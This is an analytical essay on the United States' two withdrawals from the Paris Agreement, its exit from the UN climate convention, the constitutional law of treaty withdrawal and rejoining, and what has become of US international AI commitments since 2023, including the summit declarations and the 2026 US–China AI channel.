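# US Withdrawals from the Paris Agreement and the Fragility of AI Commitments

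## The Paris Agreement: how the United States joined, left, returned and left again

The Paris Agreement is a climate change agreement that governments adopted in December 2015. Its parties aim to hold global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Each party writes its own plan for cutting greenhouse gas emissions and renews it every five years. The agreement operates under the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), which the US Senate approved, but the Senate never voted on the Paris Agreement itself. President Barack Obama brought the United States into the agreement in 2016 on his own authority, Donald Trump took the country out in November 2020, Joe Biden brought it back early in 2021, and Trump took it out again in January 2026.

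*The Trump Administration Steps Back from International Environmental Cooperation* (Knox, Bodansky and Rajamani, 2025) argues that US positions now flip with every change of administration, and that this undermines confidence in the country as a negotiating partner. An international agreement on artificial intelligence could meet the same fate, since a president can make commitments on AI without a Senate vote, as Obama did when he joined the Paris Agreement. Requiring a Senate vote is the obvious remedy, but whether it would help depends on whether a later president could still withdraw without the Senate's consent.

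### The forms an American commitment can take

In international law, a treaty is any binding agreement between states, and the Paris Agreement is one. American lawyers use the word only for an agreement that the president ratifies with the advice and consent of two-thirds of the senators present, under Article II of the Constitution. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023), a Congressional Research Service guide, cites an estimate that more than 90 percent of US international agreements take another form.

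Two other forms of agreement also bind the country in international law. A congressional-executive agreement needs approval from ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress, either before or after the president signs it. An executive agreement needs no new vote, because the president joins on his own constitutional powers or on authority he finds in an earlier treaty or statute. Many lawyers treat the congressional-executive agreement as a type of executive agreement. A political commitment, such as the Helsinki Accords of 1975, is a pledge between governments that has no legal force.

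| Form | Who must approve it | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present; the president then ratifies | Presidents have claimed the power to act alone since about 1900; the Supreme Court has never ruled on the claim |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Ordinary majorities of both houses | Presidents claim the power to act alone unless a statute restricts it; some scholars disagree |
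| Executive agreement | The president | The president, unless the treaty or statute beneath it restricts him |
| Political commitment | The president or his officials | The president, at any time |

The last column is less settled than the middle one, because the Constitution sets out how to make treaties but not how to end them. In 2018 Justice Department lawyers concluded that Trump could leave NAFTA, the North American trade agreement, without asking Congress, even though both houses had approved it. Nobody tested their reasoning in court before a new trade agreement replaced NAFTA. Congress can also set the terms of an exit in advance. Mulligan notes that when it authorized membership of the World Health Organization in 1948, it provided for withdrawal on one year's notice.

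### What Paris binds its parties to do, and on whose authority Obama joined

The Paris Agreement binds its parties on some matters and leaves others to each government, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the Paris Agreement* (2025) explains. A party must submit a national plan, formally a "nationally determined contribution", every five years, and must report its emissions and its progress. It must also pursue domestic measures aimed at achieving the plan. But each party chooses the emissions target in its plan, and the agreement contains no mandatory targets or timetables. A country that promises a cut of 50 percent and manages 30 has not breached the agreement by falling short. Developed countries must also help poorer ones pay for climate measures, continuing a duty they had already accepted under the UNFCCC.

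This design made it possible to join without the Senate. Some legal scholars hold that a president needs no specific authorizing statute or treaty for an agreement if he already has the domestic authority to carry it out, it requires no change in US law, and Congress has not expressly opposed it. Plans and reports fit that description fairly well, because the executive branch can write them under its existing powers. Meeting a binding emissions target, by contrast, might well have required new legislation. Mulligan records that the Obama administration argued for Paris along these lines, as it had for an earlier agreement on counterfeit goods.

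The administration never publicly named the exact authority it was using, however. The Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements*, published in 2018, lists three possibilities. The first is the president's constitutional power alone, which would make Paris a sole executive agreement. The second is the UNFCCC, on the theory that the Senate's approval of the parent convention covered later steps to carry it out. The third is existing statutes such as the Clean Air Act. The administration may also have relied on a combination. The UNFCCC is probably the strongest basis, because much of Paris continues the convention's reporting and finance duties. But Paris was also the first UN climate treaty with specific temperature goals, which the Senate did not vote on when it approved the convention in 1992.

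Critics say no combination would be enough. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that campaigned for withdrawal, makes their case in *We’re out of the Paris Agreement—again!* It argues that Paris is a treaty in the constitutional sense because of its cost and risk to the nation, its dependence on later acts of Congress, its potential to affect state laws, and past practice with similar agreements. It also says Obama's negotiators chose the word "agreement" to keep the Senate out. Most of its criteria follow a list the State Department uses to choose between a treaty and an executive agreement.

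Much of the disagreement over consent depends on whether one looks at the agreement's binding duties or its purpose. The binding duties are to produce plans and reports, which cost little and need no new law. Critics look at the purpose, which they see as an attempt to remake the energy supply of whole economies, and find it odd that this needed less consent than a tax treaty. They have a strong case on scale and on past practice, since the UNFCCC itself went to the Senate. Their claim that the agreement requires later acts of Congress is weaker, because such acts would be needed only to reach the targets, which are not binding.

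No court has defined which international agreements must go to the Senate, and a ruling on Paris is unlikely. When opponents of NAFTA argued that it should have been an Article II treaty, a federal appeals court held that the question was political and not for judges to decide.

The Congressional Research Service examined the possible sources of Obama's authority to join the agreement and found nothing that restricted a president from withdrawing alone. *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal, disagrees. It argues that Congress, by knowing of and supporting climate diplomacy, implicitly authorized presidents to make such agreements but not to withdraw from them. On that view, Trump needed Congress's participation to leave, but he withdrew without it both times.

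### Article 28 and the first exit

The agreement's withdrawal clause, Article 28, slowed Trump down in his first term. A party cannot give notice of withdrawal until three years after the agreement enters into force for it. It may then send written notice to the depositary, the UN Secretary-General, at any time. Withdrawal takes effect one year after the depositary receives the notice, or later if the notice specifies a later date. A country that leaves the UNFCCC also counts as having left the Paris Agreement.

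The United States deposited its acceptance on 3 September 2016, and the agreement entered into force on 4 November 2016, four days before Trump won the election. He therefore could not give notice of withdrawal until 4 November 2019, and the country could not leave until 4 November 2020.

Trump announced the withdrawal on 1 June 2017, but his speech left unclear whether he thought it took effect at once. Two months later his ambassador to the UN, Nikki Haley, clarified in a letter, reproduced in the United Nations' *United States of America* (2017), that the United States would give formal notice "as soon as it is eligible to do so", unless it found suitable terms for re-engagement. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo sent the notice on 4 November 2019, the first permitted day, as the United Nations (2019) confirmed. Trump could have left both agreements within a year of taking office by withdrawing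 from the UNFCCC, whose own three-year bar had expired in 1997. Some commentators urged him to do so, but he stayed in the convention.

The exit took effect the day after the 2020 election, which Trump lost. On his first day in office, 20 January 2021, Biden signed a one-sentence instrument accepting the agreement "and every article and clause thereof" (Biden, 2021, *Acceptance on Behalf of the United States of America*). According to the UNFCCC's *UN Welcomes US Announcement to Rejoin Paris Agreement* (2021), the United States deposited the instrument with the Secretary-General the same day, which set its return for 19 February, since a new acceptance takes effect after 30 days.

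The first US absence lasted 107 days, from 4 November 2020 to 19 February 2021. The Congressional Research Service gives 77 days, which matches a count ending on the day Biden signed the instrument to rejoin.

The long wait to withdraw preserved American membership and very little else. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute, Trump "effectively kept America out of Paris during his first term" while the country was still a party. He could have done so indefinitely. In 2017 former Obama officials, State Department staff and some fossil-fuel companies urged him to stay in and replace Obama's target with a weaker one. The institute opposed this because staying in would let the next president resume Obama's policy. After the United States left, Biden rejoined with one signature, which took effect a month later.

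### The second exit

On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, Trump signed Executive Order 14162, *Putting America First in International Environmental Agreements* (Federal Register, 2025), which directed the US ambassador to the UN to submit notice of withdrawal immediately. The UN's depositary record, *United States of America* (2025), dates the notice to 27 January 2025 and the exit to 27 January 2026. Withdrawal takes effect one year after the UN receives the notice, so accounts that date the exit to 20 January 2026 are a week early.

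This exit was much faster because only the notice period was left to run. The three-year bar had expired, whether counted from the first entry into force in 2016 or from the return in February 2021, in which case it ended in February 2024. Trump also acted on his first day, whereas in 2017 he took more than four months to decide. The first withdrawal took over 45 months from inauguration to exit, and the second took a year and a week. As a result, the country would spend almost three years of his second term outside the agreement, compared with 11 weeks of his first.

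Trump also declared in the order that the United States would consider its withdrawal from the agreement, and from any obligations attached to membership, "effective immediately" on notification. The Competitive Enterprise Institute accepts this. It regards Trump's earlier compliance with Article 28 as a diplomatic courtesy, and reasons that a country that has left is no longer subject to any provision of the agreement, including the one on leaving. The argument is circular, since Article 28 governs whether the country has left. Under international law, a state may leave a binding agreement as its terms allow or with the consent of all the other parties, and Trump did not have that consent.

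The declaration therefore did not change the UN's withdrawal date, and it probably caused no breach either. Knox and colleagues note that the United States would have violated the agreement if it had failed to meet an obligation before 27 January 2026. Only two procedural duties fell due in that time, a national plan and a progress report, and the Biden administration had already submitted both. The declaration's practical effect was to let US officials stop treating the country as a member a year early.

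Critics of Obama's method of joining have noticed that Trump's order says the United States had "purported to join" international agreements. The institute reads this as a hint that Obama and Biden never validly joined Paris. If Trump meant that, it is odd that his order also sends a formal notice of withdrawal, which only a party needs to send. The institute would like him to go further and submit Paris to the Senate, where it expects the agreement to fall short of a two-thirds vote. It believes this would make it harder for a future president to rejoin alone.

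The United States still has some climate obligations after leaving. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion that all states have duties under customary international law to prevent climate harm and to cooperate, whether or not they belong to the climate treaties. A state outside the treaties that does not cooperate in an equivalent way has the full burden of showing that its policies meet those duties. Knox and colleagues think the United States is now exposed to claims on this basis.

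### What followed each exit

The United States is the only country to have quit the Paris Agreement, and it has done so twice (Schonhardt, 2026, *So long, Paris*). The Congressional Research Service found no withdrawals by other countries as of April 2025. When the first US exit took effect, the UN climate secretariat, Chile, France, Italy and the United Kingdom said in a joint statement that there is "no greater responsibility" than protecting people and the planet from climate change, as quoted in World Nuclear News' *USA formally withdraws from Paris Agreement*. On the day of the second exit, 194 parties remained, according to the UNFCCC's *The Paris Agreement*. The only other UNFCCC members outside the agreement are Iran, Libya and Yemen, which never became parties.

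Parties can stay in the agreement and still try less hard, and it is harder to tell whether they did. A UN review in 2022 found that 74 percent of the parties with new or updated plans had strengthened them. Another, in November 2024, found that the combined ambition of all the plans had stagnated. Neither review shows much about how other parties respond to a US withdrawal, because the United States had rejoined by the first and the second came before Trump's order. In the eleven weeks after the order, 17 countries submitted new plans. Some researchers expect few parties to imitate the United States, because each sets its target by its own national interest and does not make it conditional on anyone else's.

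The direct loss of emission cuts could still be large. A 2024 modelling study cited by the Congressional Research Service compared a scenario where every country met its target with one where only the United States carried on as usual. The global emission reduction was 38.2 percent smaller without US participation. That figure assumes the United States would have met its target as a member, which is doubtful.

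American targets rose with each Democratic administration. Obama promised to cut emissions by 26 to 28 percent from 2005 levels. Biden promised 50 to 52 percent by 2030, according to a timeline by the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, and then 61 to 66 percent by 2035. Even before Trump returned, Biden's main climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, was not enough to meet the 2035 target. Researchers estimated that full implementation would bring emissions 43 to 48 percent below 2005 levels by that year. Trump and Congress then began to cut back domestic climate law. In March 2025 he signed a resolution against a rule on methane fees, and in July the Environmental Protection Agency proposed to rescind the finding that gives it the power to regulate greenhouse gases. The agreement's targets are not binding, so Trump could have done all of this without leaving it.

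The United States stopped its climate finance before its membership ended. In the order, Trump told officials to cease or revoke any "purported financial commitment" under the UNFCCC, and he immediately cancelled the government's international climate finance plan. His administration rescinded a $4 billion pledge to the Green Climate Fund, which pays for climate projects in developing countries. It also dismantled the US Agency for International Development, which had supplied around a third of American climate finance in recent years, according to Knox and colleagues. The one-year notice period protected none of this money. Some of the promises had been uncertain from the beginning, such as Biden's 2021 offer of $3 billion a year for adaptation, which depended on Congress approving the funds.

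The State Department also closed its climate negotiations office, and the United States sent no official delegation to the annual UN climate conferences in Belém in 2025, when it was still a party to the Paris Agreement, or in Antalya in 2026. It still tried to influence climate talks elsewhere. In August 2025, four members of Trump's cabinet threatened to retaliate against countries that backed a plan to charge ships for their emissions.

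COP31, held in Antalya, ended without agreement on its main text. *War and US absence weigh on failed COP31 climate talks* (Nuttall, 2026) lists the US absence as one of the causes. But the talks finally broke down over a disagreement among governments that did attend. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the proposed pact, which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or scaling up climate finance.

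Many Americans attended COP31 unofficially. *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* (Volcovici, 2026) describes lawmakers, governors and former officials, encouraged by Democratic gains in that month's congressional elections, promising that the country would return to the Paris Agreement "with humility". On 27 February 2026 the United States had also given notice that it was leaving the UNFCCC, which, unlike the Paris Agreement, had the Senate's approval.

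## The UN climate convention: whether a Senate vote makes a commitment last

The UNFCCC is a good test of whether Senate approval would have protected the Paris commitment, because it deals with the same subject and has a nearly identical withdrawal clause. The Senate approved it without opposition in 1992, under President George H. W. Bush. Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal from the U.N. Framework*, by the former US climate negotiator Sue Biniaz and the law professor Jean Galbraith, records a voice vote, while Carbon Brief's *Q&A* gives the result as 92–0.

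Trump announced on 7 January 2026 that the United States would leave the convention, which no other country has ever done. The announcement came in a memorandum that covered 66 international bodies and agreements. It was unclear at first whether he meant a legal exit, because the memorandum defined withdrawal from UN bodies as no longer taking part in them or funding them. The United States gave formal notice on 27 February and remains a party until 27 February 2027, when the United Nations says the exit takes effect.

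In 2025, before Trump announced the exit, the United States failed to submit the emissions report that the convention requires. It also stopped paying its contributions, which normally make up about 22 percent of the convention secretariat's core budget. Biniaz and Galbraith doubt that the country will behave much differently as a non-party than it did as a party in 2025.

### Whether a president may leave a Senate-approved treaty alone

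Because the Constitution has no rule on leaving a treaty, members of Congress have twice asked the courts to supply one. In 1979 President Jimmy Carter ended a 1954 defense treaty with Taiwan, and Senator Barry Goldwater and other lawmakers sued. The Supreme Court dismissed the case, *Goldwater v. Carter*, without a majority opinion. Only four justices considered treaty termination a political question, though commentators often cite the case as holding that it is. In 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Russian missile defenses. Representative Dennis Kucinich challenged him, and in *Kucinich v. Bush* (2002) a federal district court held that the issue was a political question. Both withdrawals went ahead, and neither court decided whether the president had the power to make them.

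Most lawyers think presidents can withdraw from treaties alone. They usually cite section 313 of the Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law, a summary of the law that scholars published in 2018 and that is not binding on courts. Under that section, a president may withdraw alone if international law permits the withdrawal and if neither the Senate's resolution of consent nor an act of Congress limits it. Trump's exit from the UNFCCC appears to meet both conditions. He gave the one year's notice the convention requires, the Senate attached no condition about leaving when it consented in 1992, and Congress has passed no law on withdrawal since.

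Justice Department lawyers claim more power for the president than the Restatement does. In 2019 Congress required the administration to give it four months' notice before starting to withdraw from the Open Skies Treaty, which let members conduct unarmed observation flights over one another's territory. Nevitt and Patel (2026) recount in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* that when Trump decided to leave, the department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that this waiting period interfered with "the President's exclusive authority to execute treaties and to conduct diplomacy". If that is right, Congress cannot delay an exit, let alone forbid one. Congress evidently disagrees, since its defense authorization act for 2024 prohibits a president from leaving NATO unilaterally. Biniaz expects a dispute over whether such a law is constitutional.

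Harold Koh, a Yale law professor and former State Department legal adviser, rejects the mainstream view and argues that the president has "no general unilateral power to terminate or withdraw from any international agreement". He proposes a "mirror image" rule, under which leaving an agreement requires the same kind of consent as entering it. To leave an Article II treaty, a president would need the approval of Congress or of two-thirds of the Senate.

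There are good reasons to think a president cannot withdraw alone from a treaty the Senate approved. The Constitution makes both treaties and statutes the supreme law of the land, and a president cannot repeal a statute alone. It would be odd if a later president could undo alone a commitment that took a president and 67 senators to make. The Constitution's silence on ending treaties does not support the president, because the text gives him no power to end them, just as it gives the Senate no veto. Koh reads *Goldwater* and *Kucinich* as giving later presidents no independent legal basis for withdrawing, because a court that declines to decide a case has not approved what the president did.

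Requiring a two-thirds Senate vote to withdraw would let 34 senators keep the country in a treaty that everyone else wanted to leave. Koh's alternative, approval by Congress, mostly avoids this problem because it would require only ordinary majorities of both houses.

The main reply to Koh is past practice. Presidents acting alone have made almost all US treaty withdrawals of the last 50 years, according to Curtis Bradley, a University of Chicago law professor quoted in *Trump erased the Senate's 1992 vote on a climate treaty* (Schonhardt, 2026). Congress has mostly let them. This matters legally because courts judge claims of presidential power using Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in *Youngstown* (1952). Under that opinion, a president's power is at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress. When Congress has taken no position, he acts in a "zone of twilight", where its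 inaction may leave him room. Opponents of the UNFCCC exit would argue that the president's power is at its lowest ebb here, citing the 1992 vote and the money Congress has since appropriated for the convention's work. Nevitt and Patel expect this argument to fail without a recent and clear expression of disapproval from Congress. They are probably right, because the Senate's 1992 vote allowed a president to join the convention but did not require his successors to stay in it.

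Someone would also have to get the question into court. Koh points out that a plaintiff must show a particular injury, and "everybody is harmed by climate change". A state such as California could cite flood damage to its infrastructure, but the convention contains no specific duty to cut emissions, so it would be hard to blame the damage on the withdrawal. Members of Congress might do better by arguing that Trump had nullified a legislative vote. Bradley guesses that judges would either dismiss the dispute as political or rule for Trump. Koh may well have the better constitutional principle, but there is currently no obvious way to enforce it.

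### Whether Senate-approved treaties last longer

One exit cannot show whether Senate approval makes agreements last longer on average. Nyarko (2019) tried to measure this in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, published in the American Journal of International Law. He used the State Department's annual list, Treaties in Force, to track how long agreements concluded between 1982 and 2012 lasted, and counted an agreement as ended when it dropped off the list. He then applied survival analysis, a statistical method that estimates the chance that an agreement still in force will end in a given year.

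That chance was lower for Article II treaties. As Koremenos (2019) explains in a response to the study, the result held after Nyarko controlled for other influences on an agreement's lifespan, such as which president was in office. Nyarko mainly compared treaties with congressional-executive agreements, which many scholars regard as a complete substitute for them. He likens the treaty to a "pinky promise", a form that a president can use to show other countries that he is especially serious, and warns that the United States would lose something by abandoning this form.

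Swaine's *Samsons or Methuselahs?* describes several problems with this measure, though. The State Department's list does not give the reason an agreement ended. The United States may have withdrawn, but the agreement may also have expired on schedule or been replaced by a better one, and the last two reveal little about American reliability. An agreement can also stay on the list for years while the United States ignores it. In 2025, for example, the UNFCCC was fully in force, but the United States was not submitting its reports.

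Agreements that become treaties may differ from others from the start. Swaine suggests that presidents may choose the treaty form when they are already confident of the Senate's support, and that senators may insist on it for agreements with large expected benefits or costs. Both kinds of agreement might last a long time even without a Senate vote. Congressional-executive agreements mostly rest on authority that Congress gave in advance, and they suit shorter-term business that officials can renegotiate without going back to Congress. Nyarko's statistical controls account for some of these differences, but they cannot easily capture how much political support an agreement had when a president chose its form, and he is cautious about cause and effect.

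Swaine also doubts that other governments pay much attention to an agreement's form. In two of the usual examples, the SALT II and 2002 treaties on nuclear weapons, American senators, not Moscow, insisted on a treaty.

The study's period ends in 2012, before either Trump administration. By its measure, the UNFCCC would have counted as a success because it was still in force after twenty years. When the exit takes effect, American membership of the convention will have lasted about three decades longer than the country's first membership of the Paris Agreement. But the convention required little of the United States, and both parties supported it in 1992, which probably explains its long life better than the Senate vote does. Nyarko's result is good evidence that Senate-approved treaties tend to last, but much weaker evidence that sending the Paris Agreement to the Senate would have made it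 last, even if two-thirds of the senators had voted for it.

### The routes back

Under international law, a state can easily rejoin the convention. It deposits an instrument with the UN and becomes a party 90 days later. But it is unclear whether a US president could sign that instrument without a new Senate vote.

A new Senate vote would remove all doubt, but it would need the support of 67 senators if all 100 were present. A president could instead ask both houses for ordinary majorities, or join by executive agreement on his own constitutional powers, as Obama may have done with Paris. The executive agreement could become harder to justify over time. Westrate notes in *Withdrawing from the UN Climate Negotiations* that American negotiators designed the Paris Agreement so that a president could join it alone, and were still asking for a one-word change in the final hours. With no Americans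 negotiating, other governments may adopt decisions that a president could not accept without Congress.

Galbraith proposes rejoining under the Senate's 1992 vote. That resolution authorized the president to make the United States a party to the convention. It had no expiry date and did not limit him to a single, unbroken membership. Trump's withdrawal ends the country's obligations to other states but does not repeal the resolution, so a later president could act on it. Galbraith argued in 2020 that if Trump has the power to withdraw alone, "then his successor does and should have the unilateral power to rejoin", a passage quoted in Inside Climate News' *As the Trump Administration Withdraws From Climate Treaties, Legal Scholars Debate Whether*. Biniaz agrees, and Nevitt and Patel call this route the most likely and the easiest to support in law.

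Oona Hathaway, another Yale law professor, finds precedents in two UN agencies. The Ford administration began withdrawing from the International Labour Organization in 1975, and Carter rejoined in 1980 without asking Congress. Ronald Reagan withdrew the United States from UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, in the 1980s. George W. Bush later rejoined, Trump left, Biden rejoined, and Trump announced another exit. The parallel is close but inexact because Congress had approved both memberships by joint resolution. The cases show that an authorization from Congress can survive an exit, but not that the Senate's consent to a treaty can.

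Others think the Senate's consent lapsed when the US left. Joanna Depledge, a Cambridge researcher on climate negotiations, told Carbon Brief that because the convention needs the Senate's approval "there is no way back now for the US into the climate treaties". The Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group that calls the withdrawal unlawful, warns that leaving could shut the country out of climate diplomacy forever, although it also accepts that the next president could reverse the withdrawal. Probably the best argument for this view is that the Senate consented only to ratification, which Bush completed in 1992. A new accession nearly four decades later would be a different act, and the senators voted for the convention before the Paris Agreement existed.

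Michael Gerrard, who directs a climate law center at Columbia University, considers it unsettled whether a president can rejoin the convention on the basis of the Senate's 1992 vote. He adds that if judges treat leaving as a political question, which courts decline to decide, they may treat rejoining the same way. That would leave both decisions to the president. A president who relied on the 1992 vote to rejoin would have a respectable legal theory and little risk of a court blocking the move.

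Suppose a president takes office on 20 January 2029 and deposits an instrument to rejoin the convention the same day. The United States would become a party again on 20 April. Only parties to the convention can join the Paris Agreement, so the country would have to wait until then to deposit its Paris instrument, which would take effect 30 days later, on 20 May. Returning to Paris would therefore take 120 days, compared with 30 under Biden in 2021. By then the country would have been outside the convention for a little over two years and outside Paris for more than three.

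### Attempts to close the way back

The Competitive Enterprise Institute's plan to have the Senate reject Paris would not affect the Senate's 1992 consent to the convention. The institute expects the vote to work mainly through public opinion, because voters who had watched it would object if a president rejoined alone. Cancelling the 1992 consent would be a more serious obstacle to rejoining. Biniaz and Galbraith accept that the Senate could repeal its resolution of consent. Nevitt and Patel think an act of Congress could also invalidate it, since a later law prevails over an earlier one. A president could still claim the power to join alone, but that power would be at what Justice Jackson called its "lowest ebb."

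The midterm elections of November 2026 made such a repeal unlikely before 2029. Democrats won control of both houses, according to AFP's *Triumphant Democrats descend on COP31 snubbed by Trump* (2026). The new Congress will have about eight weeks to pass a bill against the withdrawal from the convention before it takes effect on 27 February 2027. Trump could veto the bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each house.

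The Democrats who went to COP31 after the elections spoke of a slower return. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of 18 House members in the delegation, called the results a chance to "start paving the way towards rejoining the Paris Agreement". EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) reports that she also acknowledged the damage to other countries' trust, and thought the United States would need a Democratic administration in 2029 to lead on climate again. In *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks* (Gelles and Friedman, 2026), John Kerry, Biden's former climate envoy, said other governments would welcome the country back so long as "there's no arrogance and there's a readiness to work".

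Those governments would have little assurance that the next membership would last longer than the previous one. Even if the three-year bar on giving notice restarted when the United States rejoined, it would end in April 2032 for the convention and in May 2032 for Paris. A president who took office in January 2033 could give notice on the first day, and the United States would be out of both a year later.

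## US commitments on AI since 2023 and what became of them

Every international promise the United States has made on AI since 2023 is weaker in law than the Paris Agreement was. Most are political commitments, which have no legal force. The United States signed the one binding treaty among them but has not ratified it. A president can simply stop acting on such promises, without following a withdrawal clause or waiting out a notice period. That makes it harder to tell when, or whether, the United States has left.

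| Commitment | Legal form | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Political commitment | Never formally revoked, but largely neglected |
| Seoul statements, May 2024 | Political commitments | Never formally revoked; the promised risk thresholds did not appear at the next summit |
| Council of Europe AI convention, September 2024 | Binding treaty, signed only | Not ratified |
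| Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Political commitment | Never formally revoked; a broader understanding followed in 2026 |
| Network of AI safety institutes, November 2024 | Political commitment | Continued under a new name |
| US–China AI dialogue, May 2026 | Political commitment | First met in September 2026 |
| US–China AI incident channel, September 2026 | Political commitment | Agreed by both governments; design unclear |
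| US–China understanding on military AI, November 2026 | Political commitment, as a US official described it | New; neither side has explained how it will work |

### What the Biden administration promised

In November 2023 the British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU endorsed a declaration warning that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They resolved to identify shared risks, support joint research and meet again, but the declaration did not require any government to regulate AI.

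The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced more specific commitments. Leaders of the United States, nine other countries and the EU promised closer cooperation between the public institutes that test AI models. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU said they would work out the thresholds at which a model's risks become severe, for example when it could evade human oversight. They planned to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France, but that summit's statement contained no thresholds. The change of US president cannot fully explain the omission, because about 60 signatories accepted the statement without them.

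The institutes formed an international network in San Francisco in November 2024, two weeks after Trump won the election. The network had ten members, and the United States was its first chair. Members agreed to work together on research and on methods for testing models. The American contribution included $3.8 million from the US Agency for International Development, which Trump began to dismantle two months later.

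The United States signed the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law on the day it opened for signature, 5 September 2024. The council is a human rights organization of 46 European states, but countries elsewhere can join some of its treaties, including this one. Parties must ensure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights. They must also address the risks from private companies, though they have some choice about how. A party can leave with a little over three months' notice, and the treaty has no initial waiting period like the one in the Paris Agreement.

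The United States signed the AI convention but will not become a party unless a president ratifies it, either with the Senate's consent or as an executive agreement. The Senate approved an earlier Council of Europe treaty, on cybercrime, in 2006. Until it ratifies a treaty, a signatory has only a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, and it can end that duty by announcing that it does not intend to join. Trump did this in 2019 with the Arms Trade Treaty, which Obama's administration had signed. He could do the same with the AI convention by sending one letter, but he has little reason to, since an unratified convention requires almost nothing of him.

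### How domestic changes weakened the promises

Trump formally revoked one important domestic AI policy, Executive Order 14110, which Biden had signed two days before the Bletchley summit. The order required companies to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold above what any model was then known to have used. It also directed federal agencies to work on standards and testing, and it gave the American delegation at Bletchley a concrete policy to show other governments.

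Trump revoked Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day he ordered the second exit from the Paris Agreement. Three days later he told officials to review everything agencies had done under the order and undo whatever conflicted with his aim of American dominance in AI. Neither step changed the Bletchley or Seoul texts, but the US promise to cooperate on safety is worth less now that the government has dropped its own reporting rules.

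The US AI Safety Institute, which Biden's administration had created inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal measurement and standards agency, lasted longer. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He kept its voluntary testing of companies' models, especially for risks involving cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and gave it the job of assessing foreign AI systems. He also told it to resist what the administration saw as burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Lutnick could make these changes without Congress's approval because Congress had not established the institute by statute.

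In December 2025 the international network also dropped "safety institutes" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United States remained a member, and Britain became its coordinator. Of all the Biden-era commitments, this one has probably survived best in practice, partly because testing is useful to an administration worried about Chinese models and cyberattacks, regardless of its view of the term "safety".

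The Bletchley summit also commissioned an international scientific report on AI safety, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The United States joined other governments in backing the first full edition in January 2025 but declined to back the second in February 2026. It had no legal duty to back the report, but supporting shared research was one of the few definite commitments in the declaration, and the refusal comes closer to abandonment than anything else in the summit record.

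### Refusals to join something new

The United States made its best-known reversal on AI at the third summit, in Paris in February 2025, when it refused to sign the summit's statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which China, India and the EU accepted. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

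Refusing to sign the next summit's statement was not a withdrawal, because the United States had never promised to sign it and the Bletchley and Seoul texts remained as they were. Britain also refused, complaining that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address national security enough, and nobody took this as Britain leaving the commitments it had made at its own summit. The American refusal is weaker evidence of broken promises than people sometimes claim, but it did signal a change of policy, because the previous administration had signed the main texts of both earlier summits.

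A year later, at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The Trump administration then joined China and more than 80 other countries in endorsing the closing declaration, which relied on voluntary initiatives. The administration evidently objects less to summit declarations than to anything that might lead to international control.

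Trump put the objection more strongly at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026. *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* (Prescott, 2026) reports that he compared worries about AI safety to other "hoaxes", including climate change, and said that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. No such scheme existed, so the speech did not withdraw the country from anything, but it suggests that this administration is unlikely to join a binding global treaty on AI. Prescott also points out that the administration's own policy has been unsteady, since earlier that summer it had restricted the release of Anthropic's Fable model and then quickly lifted the restrictions.

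### What Trump agreed with China

Trump's officials had already been negotiating with China about AI when he gave that speech. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping had agreed to a dialogue. One contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* called the start of this institution-building one of the summit's profound but less noticed achievements.

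Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the dialogue first met in September. It was the first such dialogue under Trump, but American and Chinese officials had already held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, after Biden and Xi agreed to them the previous November. Those talks never reached a second round. Trump has therefore revived a Biden-era idea after a gap of more than two years.

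Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September. They discussed a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). Bessent said they had agreed to set up a formal mechanism with an emergency line. But when a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about this on 24 September, its spokesman would not confirm it and referred the question to other departments, according to Yicai's *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？* (2026).

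China confirmed the channel two days later. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet on the Washington summit, which said the two countries had agreed on "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council used almost the same sentence, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also attributes the announcement to both governments. On 30 September, Prescott cited a report that the channel lacked "explicit sign-on from China", but the State Council had already issued its statement by then.

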